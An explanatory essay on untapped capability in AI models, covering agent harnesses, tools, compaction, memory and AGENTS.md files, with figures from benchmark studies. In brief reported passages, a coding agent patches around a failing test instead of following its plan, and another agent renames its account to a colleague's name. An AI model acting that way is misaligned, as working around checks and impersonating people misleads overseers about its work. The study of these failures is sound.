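# Untapped capability in existing AI models: what scaffolding, tools and integration into work can add

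## What the claim says and how an AI agent is built

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI models could do and what people get from them in practice. Many writers who expect AI to soon change the economy think this gap is wide. They argue that today's models lack tools, information, memory and integration into work, and that supplying these would bring large gains even if no company trained a better model. Critics reply that the gains are small or fragile, or that the next model will make the additions unnecessary. The two sides disagree about how much of an AI system's performance comes from the model and how much from everything around it.

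### One task, two set-ups

Suppose a finance manager wants a two-page note on why the Leeds office overspent its travel budget by £40,000 last quarter, and types the request into a plain chat window with no files attached. The request goes to a model, which is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its internal numbers, called weights, stay fixed once training ends. The model has a lot of general knowledge about travel budgets but no information about the Leeds office. At best, it writes a note on the usual causes, such as late bookings or an unplanned conference, and leaves blanks for the figures, but it may fill those blanks with made-up numbers.

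The company can now give the same model, with its weights unchanged, access to shared folders, a search function, a command line for running small programs, and a file of notes from earlier sessions. Each outside function that the model can call is a tool. The harness, which many writers call a "scaffold", is the software that connects the tools to the model. It also supplies the instructions, selects the text that the model receives and applies the rules for stopping. An agent is a model running in a harness that lets it act, see the result and act again.

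The work runs in a loop. The harness sends the model one long text containing the manager's request, some standing instructions, and a description of each tool with the format for calling it. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file itself. It replies with a line in the agreed format requesting a list of the files in the travel folder. The harness reads that line, runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole thing back. With the file names in its input, the model requests the ledger and writes a short program to total the spending by month. The program crashes because half the dates are in American order. The harness passes back the error message, and the model writes a corrected version, which runs. Some rounds later the reply contains no tool call, only the finished note, and the harness delivers it to the manager. If the model had kept repeating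 steps without making progress, a stopping rule, such as a limit of fifty rounds, would have ended the run.

The text grows with every round, and a model can only take in a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the ledger and correspondence are about to exceed this limit, the harness has to shorten the history, usually by having a model summarise it (compaction), or hand part of the job to a subagent. A subagent is a separate model run, which here might read four hundred receipts in its own context window and return only the totals. The harness can also run a verifier, which automatically checks whether an output is correct. Here that might be a script that confirms the figures in the note add up to the ledger total, though such a script can't check whether the explanation is right.

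Nothing carries over from one session to the next unless the harness stores it. This memory is often just a file that the harness saves at the end of one session and inserts into the text at the start of another. In the Leeds case, the file includes a note from the spring that the company had moved two sales teams from the York office's accounts to those of Leeds, and that nobody had adjusted the budget. The move explains £25,000 of the £40,000, and no model could have inferred it from general intelligence alone.

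Both versions used the same model, but the agent was far more useful than the bare model. But the example favors the claim, because the bare model lacked information, which software can supply. If the agent had read every file and still picked the wrong explanation, more tools would not have fixed the mistake.

### How "overhang" came to mean this

The word "overhang" first referred to hardware. *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software. Once one such system existed, many probably would. Two years later a blog post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, applied the word to a world that had been able to build transformative AI for some time without anyone realising it. The post put the computing cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model,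 at about $5 million, compared this with roughly $100 billion a year in research and capital spending at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and concluded that a model a hundred times larger was affordable almost immediately. In both senses the unused resource is the means to build or run a new system. Closing an overhang of the 2020 kind takes a bigger training run, whereas people now say an overhang could be closed without one.

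By 2023 the word also referred to hidden abilities in an existing model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). At release, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of the model's abilities, so nobody knew all the ways it could be misused.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the idea its most quoted form in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), where he coined "unhobbling" for removing limits that keep a model's abilities from being used. He argued that GPT-4 had the raw intelligence to do a fair share of many people's jobs, but was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and had not read the company's documents or talked to anyone on the team. It had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, and could not spend a week completing a project on its own.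 He also applied the term "overhang" to thinking time. A person who thinks at about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute uses hundreds of tokens in a few minutes and millions in several months, while GPT-4 could use only hundreds coherently on one problem.

Unhobbling covers more than harnesses. The essay's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and other improvements made after the main training run, all of which change the model's weights. According to a footnote, models will also need "a new kind of training" before anyone can exploit the thinking-time overhang, the largest in the essay. So some gains from unhobbling come from a somewhat different model rather than a fixed one.

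OpenAI took up the word in December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Altman described an old habit of sorting possible futures by whether powerful AI comes soon or late and whether it then advances slowly or fast, and he added a third axis, the size of the overhang. He had assumed that the world would quickly work out how to use a valuable model. Instead, most people were asking GPT-5.2, the company's newest model at the time, the same kind of question they used to ask GPT-4. Kantrowitz objected that many businesses try these models and report no return. Altman answered that people are slow to change how they work, and admitted that his own routine had changed little. That may be true, but use would also be low if the models were less useful than their test scores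 suggest.

Three OpenAI publications used "capability overhang" in three different senses within days of each other in January 2026. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) described it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) described it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), by a former British finance minister who now heads OpenAI's programme for governments, described it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

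These are different quantities. If everyone used the tools equally badly, Osborne's gap would disappear, but the other two would not shrink. The report's measure compares heavy with typical ChatGPT users by how much reasoning the model does for them. OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, since even the heaviest user does not show the most a model can do. In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the German technology site heise online criticized the report for equating heavier use with higher productivity and for not mentioning that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. This criticism means that usage figures cannot establish the size of the overhang, though it does not show that the overhang is small.

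### Three claims

People who say that current AI has untapped capability may mean any of the following.

1. Better harnesses raise the performance of a fixed model.
2. The gains from better harnesses rival those from a new model generation.
3. Existing models would already be transformative, with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, if organisations fully integrated them into work.

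Hardly anyone disputes that harnesses help to some degree, and the Leeds example is enough to show that they do. It is still unclear how much they help, on which tasks, and how much extra computing they need.

Judging whether the gains rival those from a new model generation requires measuring both on the same scale, for instance by comparing an older model in a good harness with its successor in a plain one. Aschenbrenner comes close to this claim when he judges the gains from unhobbling to be roughly as large as those from more computing power and from more efficient training methods. But he counts gains from retraining as well as from the harness, and he calls unhobbling the hardest of the three to quantify.

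The claim that existing models would already be transformative has fewer defenders than the debate suggests. Aschenbrenner expected that an AI able to fill a remote worker's job would probably need a somewhat better model than GPT-4, though possibly not much better. Altman told Kantrowitz that if progress froze at GPT-5.2, the world could still draw a huge amount of further value and revenue from it. Huge revenue for one company, or even a whole industry, can still fall far short of an industrial revolution. OpenAI expects AI to enable double-digit GDP growth as the technology advances, but it does not promise this from the models of January 2026.

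Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a harness doubles a model's score on a programming test, that is evidence that harnesses matter, but almost no evidence for the economic claim. Existing models could also be transformative even if harnesses add much less than a new generation of models would, if the main obstacle is that organisations have not adapted their work to use them.

### The elicitation gap and the integration gap

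An overhang can have two distinct causes. One is an elicitation gap, where a model could do a task but nobody has yet got it to. Elicitation is the work of getting a fixed model to show the most it can do. The other is an integration gap, where a model in a harness can already do the task but no organisation is set up to use it. Integration is the work of fitting AI into an organisation's data, permissions, procedures and division of labour.

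If the Leeds agent writes a muddled note because its instructions are poor and compaction has removed the line about the York teams, the problem is an elicitation gap, and an engineer could fix it in an afternoon. But the agent might write an excellent note whenever engineers try it on a copy of the files, while the company's security rules keep it away from the real ledger and the budget committee meets only once a quarter. Changing the prompt won't help in that case. One way to tell the two cases apart is to move the agent to a test environment with every file and permission it needs. If it succeeds there and the company still gets nothing from it, the problem is an integration gap.

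If a model succeeds at a task in a better harness, it had the ability all along. If it still fails, it may lack the ability, or it may need a harness that nobody has found yet, and the two cases look the same from the outside. This makes the belief in an elicitation gap hard to refute, which is a good reason to count only gains that somebody has measured.

Some cases involve both the harness and the company. Like the new hire who arrived five minutes ago, an agent may lack the company's documents, either because the harness doesn't supply them or because the company won't let the agent read them. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, by OpenAI's Fidji Simo, sets out a plan for 2026 that also mixes the two. Simo promises memory and connected apps, which are harness work, and an understanding of each organisation's documents, systems and workflows, which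 the organisation has to permit.

The distinction matters for timelines because the gaps close at different speeds. An elicitation gap can close with a software update that reaches every user within days, so abilities may jump without a new model. Forecasters who watch only training runs would miss the jump, as would safety testers who used a weak harness. An integration gap closes at the pace of procurement, legal review and staff retraining. It delays the economic effect of existing abilities, but also means growth could continue for years after model progress stopped.

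Aschenbrenner thought companies might still be doing the tedious work of fitting half-capable models into their business when a model arrived that they could simply drop into a remote job. Economic value would then come in a sudden jump, and much of the integration work would have been wasted. He also argued that integration matters little for AI research itself, so if models can automate that research, slow adoption in medicine or law will not hold back further progress. A forecast of when AI will speed up its own development therefore depends heavily on the elicitation gap, while a forecast of GDP depends on both that gap and integration.

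### The counterclaim

Sceptics about harnesses make three points. The gains may be small in a fair comparison. They may be brittle, so that a harness tuned to one model and one test does nothing on another. Or the next model may do unaided what the current one needs a harness to do. For example, asking a model to reason step by step began as a prompting trick, and developers have since trained models to do it unasked. If this usually happens, adding future harness gains to future model gains counts some of the same progress twice.

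Recent experience with coding agents gives the sceptics good evidence. In a remark that Willison (2026) reproduced that February, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited the models, which had become better, more coherent over long tasks and more persistent. But two months earlier, in a post that *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes, he felt that he could be ten times more powerful just by combining what had become available over the past year, and he listed subagents, memory, permissions, tools and a dozen other parts of a harness. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, traces the change to Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", and quotes Willison's view that a small improvement in the models had tipped them over an invisible line. Karpathy's two remarks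 are compatible, because a harness may help only once the model inside it is good enough. If so, no single episode like this can show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness.

Commenters on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* disagreed along the same lines. One thought that current harnesses could still be improved a great deal. Another described a programming change for which Claude Code wrote a correct plan but skipped a step while carrying it out. Tests caught the error, and the agent added a workaround instead of following the plan. It fixed the mistake once it was told to re-read the plan. The commenter concluded that a human colleague would have done far better, which is fair. But the reminder contained no new information, so the model was already able to make the change, and a harness that forced it to re-read the plan after every failed test might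 have led to the same fix without a person stepping in.

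## Why a fixed model could do more than it does

Aschenbrenner's argument that existing models could do much more has four steps:

1. Models have a lot of raw ability that they don't show in ordinary use.
2. A few specific limits block that ability.
3. Removing those limits costs little compared with training a larger model.
4. Models can therefore become much more useful with no increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training.

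### Ability, limits and the cost of removing them

Aschenbrenner's first example of hidden ability is mathematics. A person who had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually get it wrong, and until about 2022 people mostly used language models this way. Asking a model to write out its reasoning first, known as chain of thought, raised its scores without changing any weights. He also cites SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, where GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14% to 23% in the harness of Devin, an early coding agent. On tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4's score rose from 5% to 20% and then to nearly 40%. The METR figures are weaker evidence of what a fixed model can do, because the first rise came from further training and the second from a mixture of training, tools and a better harness.

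Stronger claims about hidden ability are hard to test. The researcher Aaron Scher gives the example of a claim that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years of work by a strong team and a tenth of the original training compute. He thinks most people who worry about AI risk would call this false, but he sees no way to disprove it. Companies replace their models within months, so nobody spends years getting the most out of an old one.

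There is also a mathematical reason why a harness can add ability. A model that reasons only briefly can do few operations in sequence, while some problems, such as finding whether a route exists through a network, seem to need many. A harness can run the search itself and call the model at each step. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that this gives an advantage, assuming a conjecture from complexity theory that shallow circuits cannot solve all problems of this kind. The paper also compares models in harnesses with "students", which are models that learn to reproduce the harness's results on their own. Students of the same size did worse than the models in harnesses, but larger students and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The advantage is therefore greatest over models that reason briefly, and current models often reason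 at length.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from longer thinking, based on an analogy with the board game Hex. In Hex, about 16 times more computation during play can replace a tenfold increase in training. If language models followed a similar rule, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth about 1,000 times more training, which he likens to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The analogy may not hold, because most work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that Hex has.

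Early readers doubted this step most, because more room to think would not help GPT-4 until somebody found a way to keep it on track. The essay offers little on how to do that beyond the hope that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough. If it was not, turning a chatbot into an agent was a research problem of unknown size, and much larger than the word "unhobbling" suggests. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, similarly objected that internet access does not teach a model when to search or which results to trust. Several of his examples of what models could not do, such as five-digit arithmetic, are now out of date, but his point about judgement still holds, because a harness can provide a tool but using it well is usually up to the model.

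Aschenbrenner was largely right about how much extra training compute longer thinking would take. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), such models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. But OpenAI removed the limit on long thinking by changing the weights, so o1 is weak evidence about what a harness can do for a fixed model. The extra compute required may also have risen since. An article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page attributes GPT-5's relatively low total training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training, the training that follows the main run, on a smaller model. Post-training on that scale is a major part of building a model.

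### Small errors over many steps

A harness can also help by catching mistakes, even if it doesn't make the model better at any single step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one uncorrected error ruins the task. With no corrections, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Now suppose the harness checks every step, catches 90% of the errors and has the agent retry those steps once, again with a 99% chance of success. A step still ends up wrong if the agent makes an error that the check misses (probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001), or if the check catches the error but the retry fails (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009). The error rate per step falls to 0.00109, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.99891^100, or about 90%. With the same model, the longest task that the agent completes at least half the time grows from 68 steps to 635.

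*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this idea to an extreme by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps, so that the model can handle one at a time. It also treats a badly formatted answer as a possible sign of faulty reasoning, which gives the harness an easy way to detect some errors. Few office jobs can be split so neatly, and in many of them, as in the Leeds example, a script can check only part of the result.

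The 90% detection rate is the most optimistic number in the calculation. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only 18.74% of its wrong steps on two tests of multi-step tool use. At that rate, the 37% in the example would rise only to about 44%.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by a wide range of models and harnesses in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent never detected the error in 38.5% of runs and still solved the task in 30.5%. At that recovery rate, success in the 100-step example would rise from 37% to 56%. Adding a second model to find mistakes is not an easy fix, because the best of six leading models located the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs.

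Rahman and colleagues also found that whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended on the task and the feedback it gave, not on which of the harnesses they studied ran the agent. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment's feedback exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer more often noticed an error but stayed stuck. A harness can still add feedback that the task lacks. When they trained a small verifier and used it to choose among several runs by the same agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one test, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on another.

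Failed runs often contain the information needed to fix them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A simple check that the message had reached the right person might have saved the run.

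Sometimes the harness causes the failure. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A better harness could prevent that without any change to the model. But these are all failed runs, so they don't show how often agents correct themselves, and nobody reran them with the missing checks added.

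The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This clustering can make the plain formula too pessimistic. If an average error rate of 1% comes from bursts of ten bad steps, a new burst starts only about once in 1,000 steps, so a 100-step run has about a 90% chance of avoiding one. But the formula also overstates what checking can add, because an agent that has started on a wrong idea may well repeat it when it retries.

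The evidence is mixed on whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the data well. He revised this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the chance of failure falls as a task continues, so agents do better on long tasks than his first model predicted. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite for some models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant failure rate predicts 33%. However, the average over all ten models in the study fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is higher than the roughly 34% a constant rate predicts.

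Performance on long tasks may also not follow a smooth curve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

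### Translating gains into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common scale for better harnesses and better models, called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an improvement added, and a model without the improvement would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

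Suppose ten times as much training compute adds 8 points to a test score, and a search tool adds 6. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the tool raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(6/8), or about 5.6. If a tenfold increase added only 2 points, the same 6-point gain would equal multiplying compute by 10^(6/2), or 1,000. A high multiplier can therefore mean that the tool is good or that extra training does little for that test.

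Davidson and colleagues sorted the improvements reported in published results into five types, and ran no new experiments. The table gives one example of each type.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use | Main model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged | Changed |
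| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times | Fixed |
| Harness | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times | Fixed |
| Choosing among answers | A verifier that rates 100 candidate solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times | A separately trained verifier does the rating |
| Training data | Further training on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests; over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged | Changed |

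Most of the improvements in the survey raised performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and adding them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Aschenbrenner drew on these results to estimate the value of unhobbling, but the low-compute tool and data improvements in the table changed the model's weights. The examples that left the weights fixed used far more compute per answer. By a common rule of thumb, a model with ten times the training compute needs only about three times as much compute to run, whereas LATS needs 80 times as much. Because a harness like LATS takes little compute to build but a lot to use, it is better suited to rare, valuable problems than to large numbers of routine ones.

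The LATS estimate also depends on a fragile comparison, in which GPT-3.5 in the LATS harness beats plain GPT-4, a model with roughly ten times the training compute. GPT-3.5 scored 86.9% in LATS, but four papers put plain GPT-4 at 67%, 80%, 82% and 87% on the same test. The highest of these is slightly above GPT-3.5's score in LATS.

The figures for chain of thought have a different weakness. The original estimate compared versions of Google's PaLM, the largest of which had received too little training for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, and chain of thought look better by comparison. Newer models gave smaller gains. Papers also tend to report the tests on which their method does best. Some extrapolations are absurd. On one mathematics test, the straight-line method equated the gain from further training plus a majority vote over many answers with the gain from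 1.2 million times the training compute. Many agents have no meaningful figure, because a model without tools cannot browse the web or run code, however much training it has had.

Figures from small models also don't carry over reliably to large ones. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from these techniques, but OpenAI has said that GPT-4 gained less than GPT-3.5 from fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Gains from training methods can also depend on scale, although most of the innovations tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gave only small efficiency gains that were the same at every scale. The models in the 2023 survey were also far weaker than today's, and companies have since built some of the techniques into training. Some newer models still benefit, and *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large gains for GPT-5.4-mini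 in harnesses that stronger models had built.

Epoch AI later applied the measure to reasoning models, and its central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain came from reasoning training and half from letting the trained model think for longer. Longer thinking improved results without changing the model, but it required 10 to 20 times more output. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and Epoch AI calls its own method "quite suspicious" in several respects.

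### SaferAI's forecast

If people keep finding such improvements, a model that somebody steals or releases openly will become more capable, and possibly more dangerous, over time. SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced models, wanted to know how quickly this would happen. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) estimated that each year's improvements would be equivalent to using about ten times more training compute.

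The estimate depends heavily on how well improvements combine. A prompt and a harness that both make a model check its work may fix the same errors, so multiplying their gains would count those errors twice. Lifland and colleagues ranked the five types of improvement by size, counted the largest in full and gave each of the others progressively less weight. A constant of 0.6, which they call arbitrary, sets how fast the weights fall. Their totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for harnesses and 16 for tools. The product of these is about 860 million, but the weighted formula gives about 45,000 with the constant at 0.6 and about 1,200 at 0.3. The yearly rate varies less with the constant, but still ranges from about 4 times to 40 times.

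They had almost no data for choosing the constant. In one case, when a simpler agent method called ReAct was added to LATS, the gains from the two methods multiplied in full, on a test where questions require several searches. But there must be a limit to such gains. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any such improvement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

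They also didn't hold compute per answer constant, so part of the trend reflects people using more compute for each answer. In his later notes, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Lifland advised taking the tenfold figure "very lightly". The 2024 forecast had already concluded that compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws" and recommended tracking raw performance instead. For harnesses, the most direct way to do this is to run the same model in two different harnesses on the same tasks.

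## What each part of a harness contributes

Researchers measure what each part of a harness contributes by keeping the model fixed and adding or removing one part at a time, because comparing two complete harnesses shows only which one does better. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for six parts. It started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line, and used all 200 tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark. In each task, the agent receives a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, along with the documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Models rarely rebuild a program completely, so the useful score is the share of the task's tests that the new code passes.

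In the bare harness, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. The table shows how each addition changed the score, in points, and the amount of text sent to the model.

| Part added | Score, Qwen | Score, DeepSeek | Input text, Qwen | Input text, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Compaction | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| Written plan | Small gain | Small gain | +21% | +4% |
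| General subagents | Loss | Loss | +10% | +52% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Skill files | Gain | Larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Everything together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

### File tools and the command line

With only a command line, a model can do almost anything to a file, but it has to write a shell command for every edit, and one misplaced quotation mark can ruin the result. With a file-editing tool, the model fills in separate fields for the file's name, the old text and the new text, and the harness makes the replacement. Hu and colleagues added four file tools, for reading, writing, editing and finding files, and both models improved.

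Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) and Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks). Their file tools also blocked edits to any file the model had not yet read, and checked edited Python code for simple errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the full set of tools raised the smallest Nemotron's success rate from 10.2% to 25.2%. The largest Nemotron did better with only a command line, at 69.4% against 65.8%, and at about half the cost, because it combined several operations into one command. Without the file tools, Mistral scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified but almost 7 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

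Some of the small model's gain came from its habit of using file tools, which it had learned in training. When it had only a command line, it kept calling those tools even though the harness no longer offered them, and about two thirds of its Terminal-Bench runs in that setup ended that way. A tool can therefore help because it matches the model's training, even if the command line could do the same job.

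The two studies' results differ for strong models, possibly because their tasks differ. Writing a whole program means creating and revising many files, while fixing an issue often means changing a few lines. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Context management and compaction

Most harnesses shorten an agent's history in stages. They first replace old tool results with a short placeholder, or save them to disk and leave a preview, neither of which requires a model. A model summarises the history only if it is still too long. Products differ in when they do this and what they leave intact. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), OpenAI's Codex compacts the history by the time it fills 90% of the context window and keeps the user's most recent messages word for word, up to a limit.

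Context management mainly helps by letting a run continue when it would otherwise fill the context window and fail. Fan and colleagues compared four methods of context management with none at all. With a window of 32,000 tokens, context management raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points on average. With 128,000 tokens, it added only 2.7 points, mostly because the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 79% to 9%. The four methods had similar success rates. Storing the removed text so that the model could retrieve it made no difference, because the models almost never did.

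On ProgramBench, compaction lowered both models' scores. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agents needed later. That is plausible, but the agents also stopped sooner, which accounts for most of the reduction in text. Qwen's runs fell from 104 steps to 62 and DeepSeek's from 142 to 54. The harness had a budget of 350,000 tokens, yet without compaction the average step sent only about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, so full summaries can seldom have been necessary. The harm may have come from the earlier stages of compaction, which cut tool results, or from agents treating a shortened history as a sign that the work was nearly done.

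Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found less damage in newer models with very large windows. Varying the point at which the OpenCode harness compacted, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce AI research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when the harness waited until 260,000 tokens or later. GPT-5.4's score also fell, from 0.59 to 0.43, when a smaller model wrote its summaries. These results come from only a few tasks per benchmark, including two programs from ProgramBench.

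Salle and colleagues attribute the small effect to the agent's work staying on disk. After a compaction, the agent can reopen its files and see what it has built, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation. Their ProgramBench prompt contained three rules against cheating, and the first summary left out about one of them on average, although the harness's instructions for the summary included keeping such constraints. By the tenth summary, about two were missing, since each summary builds on the one before. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Most of that loss would not show up in a score that counts only working code.

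A summary can also mislead an agent without leaving anything out. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that, after compaction, a plan written by the summarising model looks the same as a fact the agent had checked. In the Leeds example, "the overspend came from late bookings" might have started as a guess but appeared in the summary as a finding. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared agents' next actions with and without summaries, and found that recent events influenced the agent less once they were part of a summary.

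### Memory between sessions

A harness's memory can range from a few saved rules to a complete record of past work. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined the source code of coding agents, found that agents built for benchmarks usually store nothing between tasks. Among those built for everyday use, Cline and Gemini CLI save learned rules, Codex extracts notes from past sessions, and OpenCode stores complete sessions.

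Memory helps most when it holds a fact that the agent cannot find elsewhere. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small project with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved, and nothing in the code recorded that decision. Agents without memory guessed and repeated the mistake of choosing the unapproved module in all five trials, while agents with a note from an earlier session never did. This held for both a leading model and a small one. The experiment is tiny and was almost guaranteed to succeed, but plenty of workplace knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere, including the note about the York sales teams.

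Memory of how to solve problems has helped much less. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested it on 111 coding tasks, a favourable set because it included only tasks where a note from earlier work on the same project had already helped one model. When five other models received the same notes, four solved 1.1 to 4.5 points more and one showed no change, but none of these differences could clearly be distinguished from chance. All five did need fewer steps.

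The results were worse when existing memory products chose and wrote the notes themselves. In 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system, the agent did no better than with no memory, and usually did worse. The systems generally found relevant history but delivered it in a poor form. After one system supplied a 334-line record about a different issue, a model that had previously solved the task in all four attempts failed all four. The length of such records seemed to be the main problem, since deleting lines at random helped almost as much as deleting the lines that looked like stray instructions. In 42% of cases, there was also no room for improvement because the model already solved the task every time without help.

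Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tried to avoid this by reducing each past run to a note of about 270 tokens on where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. The harness held back the detailed record until the agent failed a test, showed it once and then removed it. Over three runs of 99 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 27.6% with this memory and 24.9% without it, at 17% lower cost. The gain in tasks solved could be chance (p = 0.22). Ordinary summaries and full transcripts did not help the agent solve more tasks, even when the researchers supplied the right past case. A full transcript raised the cost per task by about 70%, even though the agent explored less on its own and runs shortened from 70 turns to 50.

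Small gains like these can easily be noise. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a simpler form of memory, in which the harness reminded a small Gemma 4 agent of its last finding. The reminder seemed to add 6.3 points on the first 48 tasks, but the agent's score without reminders also changed by 6.3 points when it ran again. On 50 new tasks, the agent solved 18 with reminders and 23 without.

### Instruction files and skills

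Developers can also write the notes themselves. More than 60,000 public software projects now contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically describes the project's layout, the commands for building and testing it, and the team's conventions. Makers of coding agents recommend having one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using four pairings of model and harness. It built 138 new tasks from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, because the projects in popular benchmarks have none. It also used 300 standard SWE-bench tasks with agent-generated files. Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the standard tasks and 2% on the new ones, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised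 success by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task; otherwise, they almost never used it. Agents given the files also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the relevant files any sooner, presumably because they could find these quickly by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting human-written ones to requirements that an agent would not find elsewhere in the project.

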